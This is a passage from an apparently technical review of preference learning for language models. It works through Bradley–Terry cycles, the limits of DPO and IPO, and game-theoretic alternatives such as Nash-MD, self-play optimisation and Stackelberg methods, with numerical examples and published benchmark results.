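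Checking triples is enough, because any longer cycle contains a cycle of three. For example, a cycle of four might have a beating b, b beating c, c beating d, and d beating a. If a beats c, then a, c, and d form a cycle. If c beats a, then a, b, and c form one.

The Bradley–Terry model requires far more than the absence of cycles. *Recent advances in the Bradley--Terry Model* (2026) explains this by counting parameters. There are n(n − 1)/2 preference probabilities for n actions, but the model has only n − 1 free scores. With ten actions, nine scores have to reproduce 45 probabilities.

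In an example from Liu and colleagues, two raters rank the responses a, b, c and three rank them c, a, b. The majority preferences contain no cycle, and c beats both a and b by three votes to two. But a beats b by five votes to none, so its win rates sum to 1.4, against 1.2 for c. DPO with a small τ picks a. Scores that match every majority preference exist here, but the Bradley–Terry fit doesn't produce them.

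Some data fit the model by construction. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) proves that a score always exists if the winner and the loser of each comparison are drawn independently. Suppose a "good" generator produces response y with probability G(y), a "bad" one produces it with probability B(y), and the good generator's response always gets the label of winner. The odds that y beats y′ are then

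G(y)B(y′) / (G(y′)B(y)),

which is a Bradley–Terry model with score log(G(y)/B(y)). People who build synthetic comparisons from a strong and a weak model can therefore rule out cycles by design. The resulting score measures how typical a response is of the strong model, though, which need not be what a rater would prefer.

### Are cycles nearly certain?

Liu and colleagues go further and argue that cycles are almost unavoidable. They assume that each rater draws a ranking from a Luce model. Every response i has a positive weight λᵢ. A rater picks the first response with probability proportional to its weight, then the second from those that remain, and so on. If there are at least three raters and the weights stay within fixed bounds, the probability of at least one majority cycle among n responses is at least

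1 − c₁ exp(−c₂n),

where the constants c₁ and c₂ are positive and depend on the number of raters and on the bounds. They conclude that scores will fail to represent human preferences with high probability.

For example, with three equally weighted raters, three responses form a cycle with probability 1/18, or 5.6%. A set of 300 responses can be split into 100 separate groups of three. These groups are independent, so the chance that none has a cycle is (17/18)¹⁰⁰, about 0.3%.

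However, the Luce model does not itself produce cycles. Liu and colleagues show that it is equivalent to giving each response a random timer, exponentially distributed with rate λᵢ, and ranking the responses in the order their timers go off. The probability that i comes before j is then λᵢ/(λᵢ + λⱼ), which is the Bradley–Terry model with score log λᵢ. In a large enough population of such raters, majority preferences follow the order of the rates, so they form no cycle unless there are ties.

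The cycles in the theorem come from asking few raters about many responses. With weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, three raters produce a cycle 1.5% of the time, while 101 raters produce one less than once in a million times.

Equal weights are the exception. With them, cycles become nearly certain as the number of responses grows, regardless of the number of raters, but every preference is an even split, so there is nothing to learn. A method that returns the reference policy is then correct.

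The theorem is therefore more useful as a warning about small panels than as evidence about what people want. If three raters vote on every pair in a long list of responses, the majority votes will almost certainly contain cycles, and a score fitted to a larger population will disagree with some of those votes. The disagreement would mostly be an advantage, because the score averages out the noise in the votes.

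Liu and colleagues also randomly drew the share of a population holding each of the six possible rankings of three responses. About 6% of the draws gave a cycle, but this figure doesn't measure how often cycles occur in real populations.

### Measuring cycles in real data

For evidence of cycles in real data, Liu and colleagues cite a 2001 study by Kurrild-Klitgaard, and *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites work on intransitive choice going back to Tversky in 1969. These citations support the claim that cycles exist, but they don't establish how often people or language-model judges have cyclic preferences between responses to the same prompt. Liu and colleagues' argument doesn't depend on a measured rate.

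Such a rate would also be easy to misread. If raters follow the Bradley–Terry model with the 0.6/0.3/0.1 preferences and each pair gets one label, the labels form a cycle 14% of the time, although the underlying preferences contain none. In the three-group example, where the underlying preferences do cycle, labels from randomly chosen raters form a cycle 33% of the time. Labels chosen by coin toss do so 25% of the time. You could therefore learn very little about whether the underlying preferences cycle from a study that reported only that 20% of triples were cyclic.

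The direction of the cycles is more informative. Under the Bradley–Terry model both directions are equally likely, so each accounts for half of the 14%. In the three-group example, the labels form the loop a over b over c over a in 8 cases out of 27 and the reverse loop in 1 out of 27. To see this difference, a study would need several labels on every pair of the same three responses, but most preference datasets have one label on one pair.

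Language-model judges are cheap enough to query repeatedly, but the order in which two items appear can affect their judgement, so Frauen and colleagues include a term for position bias in their version of the Bradley–Terry model. If a judge always chooses the first response, showing it a then b, b then c, and c then a produces a cycle every time, even though the judge has no preferences among the three. Asking about each pair in both orders turns all three results into ties.

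Bradley's taste test has enough labels to check for cycles by hand. Neither of its two complete triples has one. The majority order is version 2, then 3, then 1 in one triple, and version 2, then 4, then 1 in the other. However, the test compared only four versions of one product, which is an easy case.

### What DPO loses when no score fits

How much a cycle costs depends on its strength, and a theory paper from 2026 puts a number on that. Wills, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization*, start from the log-odds of each preference and add them up around a triple of responses. Under the Bradley–Terry model the log-odds are score gaps, so the sum, called the curl, is zero. For the uneven cycle it is

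log(0.9/0.1) + log(0.6/0.4) + log(0.7/0.3) = 2.20 + 0.41 + 0.85 = 3.45.

The curl is also the logarithm of how much more likely the labels are to form the loop in one direction than in the other. Here that ratio is exp(3.45), or about 32.

Bradley's two triples have curls of 0.56 and 0.46, with standard errors of about 0.47 and 0.48. Neither curl is clearly different from zero, which is consistent with his own test of the model.

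A preference order without cycles can still have a large curl. In the example with five raters, a beats b every time, so the curl is infinite. Curl measures how badly the Bradley–Terry model fits the preferences, and cycles are only one cause of a poor fit.

Wills and colleagues define the triangle-curl as the average squared curl over three responses drawn at random. They prove that the log-loss that DPO cannot remove is at most 1/24 of the triangle-curl, plus a term for how well the network can approximate the best scores. A bigger network shrinks only the second term. If all actual and predicted preference probabilities lie between δ and 1 − δ, the remaining loss is also at least δ²/6 times the triangle-curl.

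The uneven cycle shows how tight these bounds are. Predicting each pair's true probability would give an average log-loss of 0.54 per label. The best scores give 0.66, which is 0.125 higher before rounding, and guessing 50% every time gives 0.69. The scores therefore achieve only about a fifth of the possible improvement over guessing.

Comparing this value with the theorem requires multiplying it by two thirds, which gives 0.083, because Wills and colleagues draw both responses independently and a third of the draws pair an action with itself. The triangle-curl is 2.65, which gives an upper bound of 0.110, fairly close to 0.083. With δ close to 0.1, the lower bound is about 0.004, which is much further away.

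The second result limits how much accuracy the policy can lose. Wills and colleagues define contextual preference accuracy as the share of labels for which the policy has raised the odds of the preferred response compared with the reference. They prove that the accuracy lost is at most the square root of twice the excess log-loss. For the uneven cycle, this bound is 50 percentage points. The actual loss is 20 points, since following the majority on every pair gives 73% accuracy and DPO gives 53%.

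They add that this accuracy doesn't measure response quality. The policy can make the better response more likely relative to the worse one while making both less likely overall.

The theory excludes unanimous preferences because their log-odds are infinite. It therefore doesn't cover the three-label cycle at the start, where DPO does no better than guessing. DPO's loss there is log 2 per label, while a model that fitted each pair separately could bring the loss down to zero. Wills and colleagues suggest relaxing the exclusion of unanimous preferences, and estimating the triangle-curl from data as a practical test of the Bradley–Terry model.

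### Splitting preferences into an ordered and a cyclic part

A model can keep the scores and add a term for the cycle. For the uneven cycle, each action's score is its average log-odds against all three actions, counting itself as zero: 0.45 for a, −0.60 for b and 0.15 for c. The differences between these scores are the ordered part of the log-odds, and the remainder is the same for every pair.

| Pair | Log-odds | Ordered part | Cyclic part |
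|---|---|---|---|
| a over b | 2.20 | 1.05 | 1.15 |
| b over c | 0.41 | −0.74 | 1.15 |
| c over a | 0.85 | −0.30 | 1.15 |

On each pair, the cyclic part is a third of the curl and larger than the ordered part, which is why the scores fit so badly.

Huang and colleagues build this split into a preference model for language models, the Hybrid Reward-Cyclic model. It gives each response a score r and also a vector v, and predicts that response i beats response j with log-odds

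r(i) − r(j) + v(i)ᵀ W v(j).

The matrix W is skew-symmetric, so swapping i and j flips the sign of the last term. In two dimensions, each response is a point on a circle, and the term is proportional to the sine of the angle from i to j. A response beats any other that lies less than half a turn ahead of it, so three responses spaced a third of a turn apart form a cycle in which each beats the next. With a scale of 1.33, the term is 1.15 for every pair in the cycle, and combining it with the scores reproduces the uneven cycle exactly.

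An earlier design, the General Preference Model, uses only the vectors. Huang and colleagues prove that it cannot always represent a response that beats every member of a cycle, as action 4 does in the four-action table. Vectors on a circle cannot represent this table, because action 4 can only beat the other three if they all lie within the half turn ahead of it, and three actions that form a cycle have to surround the centre. More dimensions solve the problem for this table, but Huang and colleagues show that any fixed number of dimensions is too few for some cycle. The hybrid model solves the problem by giving the dominant response a high enough score.

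A network that reads two responses together could represent any preferences without such geometry, but it has to run once per pair, which means 4,950 runs for 100 responses. The vector models process each response once, then compare the resulting vectors with arithmetic that takes little compute. *Recent advances in the Bradley--Terry Model* describes a statistical alternative that estimates the whole table of preference probabilities under other structural assumptions, for example by matrix completion.

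In tests on synthetic data that mixed an order with cycles, the hybrid model learned faster and predicted more accurately than the General Preference Model. On RewardBench 2, a benchmark for models that judge responses, Huang and colleagues report improvements over both the Bradley–Terry model and the General Preference Model, for example 1.23% with Gemma-2B-it, a small open model. They single out the benchmark's section on ties.

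This is weak evidence that cycles matter in practice. The researchers deliberately put cycles in the synthetic data. The gain on the benchmark is small, and handling ties well is different from representing a cycle. A model with extra parameters might also predict ordinary preferences slightly better for reasons unrelated to cycles.

A better preference model also leaves open what the policy should do. A policy trained only on the ordered part would pick a again. Huang and colleagues therefore use a training method called Dynamic Self-Play Preference Optimization instead of turning their model back into scores. It first trains the policy mainly on the ordered part and then phases in the cyclic part, treating the result as a game between policies. The best policy trained this way won 44.75% of comparisons on AlpacaEval 2 after adjustment for length, well ahead of a self-play method that used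 either of the older preference models.

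## The same cycle solved as a game

Scores put a first in the uneven cycle, although c beats it 70% of the time. The alternative is to judge a policy by its most dangerous opponent instead of an average one. Two policies each propose an action, a rater picks the better of the two, and the policy that proposed it wins. Write P(π beats π′) for the probability that the rater prefers the action from π. An equilibrium policy has the highest worst-case win rate:

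max over π of min over π′ of P(π beats π′).

Such a policy always exists and guarantees at least one half. No policy can guarantee more than one half, because it wins exactly half its contests with a copy of itself. Von Neumann's minimax theorem of 1928 shows that the order in which the players choose makes no difference if both may randomise. A player who chooses second can get one half by copying the opponent, so the best guarantee is at least one half. The argument requires no assumptions about scores or the absence of cycles.

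The idea comes from voting theory, where the equilibrium policy is called a "maximal lottery". Swamy, Dann and colleagues (2024) call it the Minimax Winner in *A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* and trace it to work from the 1960s.

### Solving the uneven cycle

In the uneven cycle, a beats b by a margin of 0.4 over one half, b beats c by 0.1, and c beats a by 0.2. Suppose the equilibrium uses all three actions. Each of them must then win exactly half its contests against the equilibrium, or one side could gain by switching to the best one. For a, the gain against b must cancel the loss against c, so 0.4π(b) = 0.2π(c). For b, 0.4π(a) = 0.1π(c). The solution is

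π(a) = 1/7, π(b) = 2/7, π(c) = 4/7.

Most of the weight falls on c, whereas both DPO and IPO chose a for small τ. The safest single action would also be c, because it wins at least 40% of the time against any other action, compared with 30% for a and 10% for b.

The equilibrium policy wins exactly 50% of contests against each of the three actions, so even a policy that always picks a ties with it. However, always picking a loses 70% of contests to c.

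In a cycle of three, each action's weight is proportional to the margin in the comparison that leaves it out. If a beat b every time instead of 90% of the time, the weights of a, b and c would become 1/8, 2/8 and 5/8, so the policy would pick a less often even though a had improved. An opponent who always picks a would gain more whenever the policy picked b, and the policy offsets this by picking c, which beats a, more often.

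The three-label cycle has equal margins, so its equilibrium policy picks each action with probability 1/3. If the reference policy picks a, b and c with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, DPO and IPO return it unchanged for every τ. An opponent who always picks c beats that policy 65% of the time.

If one action beats every other action more than half the time, the equilibrium always picks that action, even if another has a higher average win rate. In the earlier example with five raters, it picks c, whereas DPO with a small τ picks a.

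### Why settle for an equilibrium

One argument for the game is that comparisons are easier to give than ratings. Someone who rates an action between 0 and 1 needs to know what else was possible. The ratings also have to be sensitive enough to reward small improvements and consistent enough to compare across actions. With comparisons, training can reward an action for beating other actions from the current policy. If training converges, it converges to an equilibrium, even if the preferences contain cycles.

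The equilibrium also guarantees that no alternative reliably outperforms an action it uses. If x is an action it uses and y is any alternative, x does at least as well as y on average against actions drawn from the equilibrium. So unless x and y do equally well against every action the equilibrium uses, x does better than y against at least one of those actions.

For example, c beats a 70% of the time, but a beats b 90% of the time and c beats b only 40%, so c is not a reliable improvement on a. The guarantee is fairly weak, though. It also covers b, because b does better than a against c, even though b loses to a 90% of the time.

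### Adding the reference policy

The basic game ignores the reference policy. Munos, Valko and colleagues (2024), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, therefore penalise both players for moving away from it. The first player maximises, and the second minimises,

P(π beats π′) − τ KL(π ‖ π₀) + τ KL(π′ ‖ π₀).

Against a fixed opponent, this is the familiar KL-regularised objective with the win rate as the score. At the equilibrium the opponent is the policy itself, so

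π(a) is proportional to π₀(a) exp(P(a beats π)/τ).

The policy appears on both sides, so unlike the earlier closed form, this equation has to be solved step by step.

The game has exactly one equilibrium for any positive τ. Suppose there were two, p and q. With the penalties included, neither can lose to the other, so they tie. This means p does as well against q as q does against itself. Since q is a best reply to q, p is too. But the KL penalty makes the best reply unique, so p and q are the same policy.

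With two actions, the game gives exactly the IPO policy. If a share p of raters prefer a, its win rate against any mixture of a and b is p − 0.5 higher than that of b, so the log-ratio gap is (p − 0.5)/τ. Like IPO, the game avoids DPO's infinite gap on unanimous labels because win rates are bounded.

With three actions the two methods can differ, because IPO measures win rates against a fixed distribution of opponents. For the uneven cycle with a uniform reference, the exact solutions are:

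| τ | Game (a / b / c) | IPO (a / b / c) |
|---|---|---|
| towards infinity | 0.33 / 0.33 / 0.33 | 0.33 / 0.33 / 0.33 |
| 1 | 0.35 / 0.30 / 0.35 | 0.36 / 0.30 / 0.34 |
| 0.1 | 0.28 / 0.20 / 0.52 | 0.52 / 0.10 / 0.38 |
| 0.01 | 0.15 / 0.27 / 0.58 | 0.97 / 0.00 / 0.03 |
| towards zero | 0.14 / 0.29 / 0.57 | 1 / 0 / 0 |

At τ = 1 the methods give nearly the same results. Action a does well against a nearly uniform opponent because that opponent often plays b, which a easily beats. As τ falls, the opponent in the game plays b less often, so a gets fewer easy wins, while IPO's opponent stays the same.

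For the three-label cycle and the reference of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, τ now has an effect:

| τ | Game (a / b / c) | DPO and IPO |
|---|---|---|
| towards infinity | 0.60 / 0.30 / 0.10 | 0.60 / 0.30 / 0.10 |
| 1 | 0.64 / 0.23 / 0.12 | 0.60 / 0.30 / 0.10 |
| 0.1 | 0.43 / 0.23 / 0.34 | 0.60 / 0.30 / 0.10 |
| 0.01 | 0.34 / 0.32 / 0.34 | 0.60 / 0.30 / 0.10 |
| towards zero | 0.33 / 0.33 / 0.33 | 0.60 / 0.30 / 0.10 |

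The path between the two ends is curved. At first, the probability of a rises, because the reference picks b, which loses to a, more often than c, which beats a.

If the unregularised game has several equilibria, a small τ selects the one closest to the reference policy in KL divergence. When preferences between two actions are evenly split, every policy is an equilibrium, so the solution to the regularised game is the reference policy, as it is with DPO and IPO.

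### Mirror descent, step by step

Munos and colleagues solve the regularised game with an algorithm called Nash-MD, where MD stands for mirror descent. Each step has a step size η and three parts:

1. Mix the current policy with the reference. The mixture m(a) is proportional to π(a)^(1−ητ) π₀(a)^(ητ).
2. Compute each action's win rate against this mixture, P(a beats m).
3. Set the new policy proportional to m(a) exp(η P(a beats m)).

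The first part pulls the policy back towards the reference and the third moves it towards actions that win. Munos and colleagues use step sizes of η = 2/(τ(t + 2)) for t = 0, 1, 2 and so on. On the uneven cycle, with a uniform reference and τ = 0.1, this gives:

| After step | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (start) | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 1 | 0.52 | 0.10 | 0.38 |
| 2 | 0.42 | 0.09 | 0.49 |
| 3 | 0.36 | 0.10 | 0.55 |
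| limit | 0.28 | 0.20 | 0.52 |

In the first step, ητ = 1, so the opponent is the reference and the result is the IPO policy from the table above. By the second step, b is rare and c overtakes a.

After T steps, the KL divergence between the equilibrium and the current policy is at most 8/(τ²(T + 1)). Guaranteeing a divergence of at most 0.01 takes about 800 steps at τ = 1 and about 80,000 at τ = 0.1, so judging by this bound, weak regularisation makes the game much harder to solve.

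The bound applies to the last policy. Many older algorithms for such games only guarantee that the average of all past policies converges, while the current policy may circle around the equilibrium. Using that average with a language model would mean storing and running many copies. Playing against the mixture also means the guarantee doesn't depend on how small the reference probabilities are. MTPO, a similar method that plays against the current policy, converges too, but its speed depends on the smallest non-zero reference probability, which is tiny for a language model.

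The version for neural networks samples one response from the current policy and one from an approximate mixture of that policy and the reference. The reward comes from a preference model, a network that takes both responses and predicts which one people prefer. The weight of the reference in the mixture becomes a separate setting. At 0 the policy plays against itself, and at 1 only against the reference.

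### One policy is enough

Swamy and colleagues prove that the game can be solved by training a single policy against itself. This avoids training two policies against each other, which is often unstable and doubles the memory. Suppose two identical learners start from the same policy. Because one player's win is the other's loss, both have the same win rates from their own side and make the same update. They therefore always stay identical, so one learner playing against itself can replace the pair.

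Self-play preference optimisation (SPO) samples several attempts from the current policy, compares them, and rewards each attempt with the share of the others it beats. An attempt's reward therefore changes as the policy changes. In the uneven cycle, a gains while b is common, then c gains on a, and then b gains on c.

The basic guarantee therefore applies to the average of the policies over training. This average approaches an equilibrium if the learning algorithm has "no regret", meaning that its average reward eventually matches that of the best fixed choice in hindsight. If one policy clearly beats all others, the error shrinks roughly as 1/T over T rounds, instead of the usual 1/√T.

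Swamy and colleagues compared SPO with a scoring model that they kept retraining on new comparisons, so both methods had fresh data. One test used three actions and three groups of raters whose pooled preferences formed a cycle. SPO came very close to the exact equilibrium for a range of group sizes, while the scoring method always ended up near a single action.

A simulated four-legged robot also learned from a preference that cycles around a circle. Each final position loses to positions slightly ahead of it, and within each slice of the circle, raters prefer positions further from the centre. The robot learned to sweep out full circles over the course of training, as the symmetry of the preference suggests it should.

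SPO did less well when the researchers flipped labels at random. It matched the scoring model in some environments and was noticeably worse in others. A scoring model averages over many noisy comparisons, while SPO in this form uses each noisy comparison directly. Swamy and colleagues suggest that learning a preference model might close the gap.

### Contests between sequences of decisions

A robot, or an assistant in a long conversation, makes many choices before anyone judges the result. The same game works if each policy produces a whole sequence and the rater compares the two sequences. The policy still has to choose one step at a time, so training has to identify which steps contributed to a win.

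In theory, SPO runs a separate learner for every possible history. Each learner raises the probability of the next steps that lead to more wins on average. For sequences of H steps with A options at each step, the distance from equilibrium after T rounds is at most 8H√(log A / T), on a scale where a certain win is 1 and a certain loss is −1. Doubling the sequence length therefore requires four times as many rounds for the same guarantee.

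In practice there are far too many histories, so Swamy and colleagues use ordinary reinforcement learning and divide the reward for a sequence equally among its steps. They prove that this doesn't change which policies are optimal for a given reward. The equal split treats useful and useless steps alike, but they found that it sped up learning.

Comparing whole sequences also allows preferences that no sum of step-by-step scores can express. In one test, the preferred behavior was for a robot to collect as much reward as possible while keeping its total for the last quarter of the sequence below a limit. SPO learned to collect reward early and then collect less, while the scoring method often failed to. The scoring model scored each step without using earlier steps as input, so a model with memory might have done better.

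Munos and colleagues point to MTPO (Shani and colleagues, 2024), which extends the regularised game to multi-turn conversations.

### Do the gains come from handling cycles?

The tests with artificial cycles show that game methods can solve them. The evidence for language models is much less direct, because these methods usually change several things at once. They keep sampling new responses, change the opponent, and often use a different judge or a stronger model's answers.

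Munos and colleagues trained models to summarise Reddit posts and had PaLM 2 compare the summaries. With a mixture weight of 0.125, Nash-MD beat a standard model trained on scores in 59.8% of comparisons. Pure self-play won 48.9% against the same model, and a policy trained only against the reference won 14.8%.

All of these methods sampled new responses during training, so the choice of opponent clearly mattered. A more obvious explanation than cycles is that a policy trained only against the reference soon gets almost no signal about how to improve, since every trained model beat the reference at least 94% of the time. Munos and colleagues caution that the experiment is not meant to show that game-based methods outperform score-based ones, because the two approaches relied on different learned models.

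Tsai, Nanda and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences*, provide the most detailed test of a practical method, Direct Nash Optimization (DNO). In theory, DNO repeatedly trains the policy to raise its win rate against its current self, and the average of the policies converges to an equilibrium. The practical version makes large simplifications. In each of three rounds, Tsai and colleagues:

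- sampled five responses per prompt from the current model and added one from GPT-4o
- had GPT-4o score all six from 0 to 6
- formed pairs with a large enough difference in score
- trained with the DPO loss, using the current model as the reference

They used about 64,000 prompts, with a separate subset for each round. The table gives length-adjusted win rates against GPT-4o on AlpacaEval 2, and GPT-4o was also the judge.

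| Model | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 31.7 | 6.8 |
| Ordinary DPO on a fixed dataset | 37.0 | 7.1 |
| DNO, round 1 | 39.0 | 9.9 |
| DNO, round 2 | 41.6 | 13.6 |
| DNO, round 3 | 45.3 | 18.4 |

The training data contains no cycles, so the gains cannot come from resolving them. GPT-4o scores each response with a single number, which rules out cycles. The rounds use different prompts, so pairs from different rounds can't form a cycle for the same prompt either. Tsai and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test how the method handles cyclic preferences.

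Fresh samples are a more plausible explanation, but Tsai and colleagues did not isolate their effect with a control that runs DPO on the first-round pairs for the same number of updates. They cite a 2024 study by Tang and colleagues that points to sampling from the current policy as the deciding advantage of online training.

In a separate set of runs with Llama, removing the GPT-4o answers lowered the length-adjusted win rate from 43.9% to 37.0%, the same as ordinary DPO. Without the length adjustment, the win rate barely changed (41.8% against 40.9%). This comparison isn't controlled either, because the two runs used different data and amounts of training.

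Sampling more responses didn't help. The length-adjusted win rate was 44.9% with one new response per prompt and 43.9% with five. Carrying over some pairs from earlier rounds seems more important. Without them, the win rate was about ten points lower than in a matched run.

All these differences come from single runs. GPT-4o also supplied answers, scored the candidates and judged the result, so some of the gain may only reflect the models learning to write like GPT-4o. When Llama 3.1 70B did the scoring instead, the 8B model kept 62% of its gain. Responses also got longer, from 2,237 to 3,786 characters for Llama and from 1,375 to 7,506 for Mistral, and nobody has checked whether the length adjustment works for such long answers.

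The simplifications also change what the regularisation parameter τ does. In the theory, win rates differ by at most 1, so the target preference for any pair is at most σ(1), or about 73%. The practical method replaces this target with a label of 1, which brings back DPO's infinite gap on one-sided labels. The reference moves to the current model after every round, so τ also doesn't keep the final policy close to the original one. In practice, the total movement is limited by the small number of rounds, with one pass over the data in each.

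### Should a policy randomise?

The equilibrium policy may answer the same question differently each time, which is awkward if people expect consistent advice. It would also be hard to explain why an assistant gives answer b two times in seven when most raters prefer a to b.

The policies from DPO and IPO also randomise for any moderate τ, but a smaller τ removes the randomness. In a cycle, the game's solution must be random because any fixed choice loses to some other action more than half the time. Always picking c in the uneven cycle, for example, lowers the guaranteed win rate from 50% to 40%. This loss matters only if someone will play the opponent's part, which a user who sees one answer does not do.

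Another argument for mixing is that it serves a divided population better. Munos and colleagues give an example with three groups of nearly equal size, each with a strict preference on one pair of actions and no preference on the others. A scoring method picks one action exclusively and switches to another when the group sizes change slightly. The equilibrium gives each action a probability near one third, and these probabilities change smoothly with the group sizes.

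This doesn't hold for disagreement in general. If 80% of people prefer a and 20% prefer b, the unregularised equilibrium always picks a. It still does so at 51%, leaving 49% of people with the answer they like less. The equilibrium ensures that no other policy would win a majority against it, but it doesn't guarantee every group a share. It mixes actions only when no single action beats all the others.

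### Errors in the preference model

In the uneven cycle, comparing c more often was enough to change the top-scoring action. Munos and colleagues argue that a preference model avoids this because it estimates the probability for each pair separately. With unlimited data and a flexible enough network, its estimates don't depend on how often each pair appears, as long as every pair does. When data is limited, the model is still least accurate on the pairs that raters rarely compared.

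Small errors in the estimated preferences can change the equilibrium a lot. If the estimated probability that a is preferred to b moves from 51% to 49%, the unregularised policy switches from always choosing a to always choosing b. *Robust Nash Alignment under Preference Uncertainty* (Ahmed, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) calls this a fragile consensus. The KL penalty reduces this sensitivity. With τ = 0.1 and a uniform reference, the same change moves the probability of choosing a only from 0.525 to 0.475.

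Ahmed and colleagues propose a direct remedy, which lets the opponent choose both a policy and the preference probabilities. The probabilities must come from a set of plausible values around the estimate. A radius chosen by the user limits the total KL divergence over all pairs. The learner then maximises its win rate under the worst combination of policy and probabilities.

Suppose about a thousand labels put the preference for a over b at 51%, with a plausible range of 48% to 54%. Always picking a guarantees a win rate of only 48%. If the policy picks a with probability q, its win rate could be as low as 0.5 − 0.02q against b and 0.5 − 0.04(1 − q) against a. The two are equal at q = 2/3, which raises the guarantee to 48.7%. So when the preference is uncertain, mixing can raise the guaranteed win rate even without a cycle.

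The resulting problem is harder to solve. The opponent's two choices interact, so the minimax theorem no longer applies, a unique equilibrium is no longer guaranteed, and finding the exact worst case can be computationally intractable. Ahmed and colleagues solve an approximation that gives a lower bound on the guarantee. In their summarisation tests, other language models preferred the robust policy to Nash-MD in five of six configurations, but they say the experiments illustrate the method and do not verify its guarantees. The method only covers errors inside the chosen set, and a badly biased preference model may lie far outside it.

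### Several criteria at once

A rater could give a separate preference on each criterion, such as accuracy and tone, instead of one overall judgement. The natural goal is then a policy with a high win rate on its worst criterion against the opponent hardest for it to beat. Such a policy is called a Blackwell winner, after David Blackwell, who showed in 1956 that the minimax theorem fails for payoffs with several components.

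The failure can occur with just two actions, a and b, where a always beats b on accuracy and b always beats a on tone. If the opponent commits to a policy first, the learner can copy it and get 50% on both criteria. If the learner commits first, its best policy is to pick each action half the time. An opponent who always picks b then holds it to 25% on tone, and one who always picks a holds it to 25% on accuracy. The order of play therefore matters, and the proof that self-play works no longer applies.

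Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Back to Blackwell*, get around this by penalising only the opponent for moving away from the reference. The opponent's best reply then has a closed form, which raises the reference probabilities of responses the learner rarely beats, so only one policy needs training. For each prompt, their algorithm, PROSPER, computes this reply for every criterion and improves the policy on the criterion with the worst result.

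Qwen2.5-7B was trained with a separate checklist for each prompt and a language-model judge whose preferences were often cyclic. Splitting the checklist into single items reduced the cycles but did not eliminate them. Each variant below leaves out one part of the method.

| Model | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval 2 | AlpacaEval 2, length-adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 42.4 | 37.1 | 25.3 |
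| Checklist items combined into one score | 42.5 | 41.4 | 17.2 |
| PROSPER, one overall judgement | 44.2 | 55.3 | 38.2 |
| PROSPER, opponent fixed at the reference | 47.6 | 51.2 | 33.6 |
| PROSPER, complete | 49.2 | 55.4 | 37.6 |

Of these comparisons, the one with a fixed opponent best separates the effect of the game from that of fresh sampling, because both versions sample from the current policy. The adaptive opponent adds 1.6 points on Arena-Hard and about four on AlpacaEval 2. This gain may not come from cycles, since a stronger opponent also gives a more informative comparison. Separate criteria add five points on Arena-Hard but nothing on AlpacaEval 2.

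### Leaders and followers

Randomness also becomes unnecessary if the players take turns. *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* (Pásztor, Kleine Buening and Krause, 2025) describes a game in which a leader proposes an action and a follower sees it before replying. The follower learns to improve on the leader's action, and the leader learns to choose actions that are hard to improve on. Without regularisation, neither player has any reason to randomise.

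In the uneven cycle, the leader picks c because its worst-case win rate, 40%, is the highest of the three actions. The follower replies with b, which beats c 60% of the time. When asked to improve b, the follower gives a, and when asked to improve a, it gives c. Showing only the follower's first reply is risky because here it would always be b, the action with the lowest average win rate.

Pásztor and colleagues consider a different use, in which a user rejects answers until a good one appears. Suppose three equally large groups have the rankings from the Condorcet paradox, and the user wants a. Independent draws from the equilibrium produce a within two attempts 56% of the time and within three attempts 70% of the time. A follower that moves around the cycle produces a within two attempts 67% of the time and always within three. But with three actions, a system that drew from the equilibrium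 and never repeated a rejected answer would match the follower's rates. Any advantage for the follower would have to come from language models, where avoiding exact repetition is not enough.

In their experiments, a single model played both roles, with a prompt that asked the follower to improve the previous answer. They trained Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small open model, and used a preference model fitted to human judgements to compare the results. The leader tied with Nash-MD, winning 50.3% of the time. The follower beat Nash-MD 59.4% of the time and its own leader 60.5% of the time, but it requires generating a second response.

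Nash-MD was much less useful as a follower. When asked to improve its own answers, it won 49.3% of the time, so the gain depends on training for the task, not just on a second attempt. In a larger test with an 8B model, the follower's length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was 44.6%, compared with 35.0% for the leader. But the follower's accuracy on IFEval, which tests following precise instructions, was 61.9%, below the leader's 71.7% and the model's 67.5% before training.

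## Actions with missing comparisons

Solving comparisons as a game requires a preference for every pair of actions, but real datasets rarely cover every pair. An action may be missing a comparison with just one other action, have comparisons but no wins, or not appear in the data at all.

### A missing link

Deleting the label on a and c from the consistent order of three actions leaves (a, b) and (b, c). IPO can then meet its target log-ratio gap of 1/(2τ) exactly for both pairs. The first row below gives the result at τ = 1 with a uniform reference policy, and the other rows add a label on the missing pair.

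| Labels | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a, b), (b, c) | 0.51 | 0.31 | 0.19 |
| the same plus (a, c) | 0.45 | 0.32 | 0.23 |
| the same plus (c, a) | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |

Oddly, adding the label "a beats c" weakens the policy's preference for a. The gaps between neighbouring actions already add up to 1 from a to c, and the extra label pulls that total towards its target of 0.5.

Leaving out the comparison between a and c produces a sharper policy than any answer to it would. If a share p of raters prefer a to c and the three pairs have equal weight, the gap between neighbours is p/(3τ), which is at most 0.33 at τ = 1. The derivation of the IPO loss draws both actions independently from the same distribution, so every pair has to be possible. Without one of the pairs, the loss no longer targets average win rates. The sharpening grows with the length of the chain. With ten actions, τ = 1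 and labels only between neighbours, the top action gets 40%, compared with 15% when every pair has a label.

DPO always picks a on the first two datasets. If raters sometimes disagree, it infers the missing preference between a and c by multiplying odds. When 80% prefer a to b and 80% prefer b to c, the implied odds that a is preferred to c are 4 × 4 = 16 to 1, a probability of 94%. The data can't confirm this because they don't compare a with c. At τ = 1, the policy picks a, b and c with probabilities 0.76, 0.19 and 0.05. If only 60% of raters prefer a to c, training on labels for all three pairs would instead give 0.53, 0.30 and 0.17.

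### When a finite fit exists

A finite, unique Bradley–Terry fit requires a strongly connected graph, meaning that however you split the actions into two groups, at least one action in each group has beaten an action in the other.

Suppose the actions are divided into two groups. If one group wins every comparison between them, the best-fitting gap between their scores is infinite, as with unanimous labels. If there are no comparisons between the groups, shifting all of one group's scores by the same amount leaves the loss unchanged, so the fit isn't unique.

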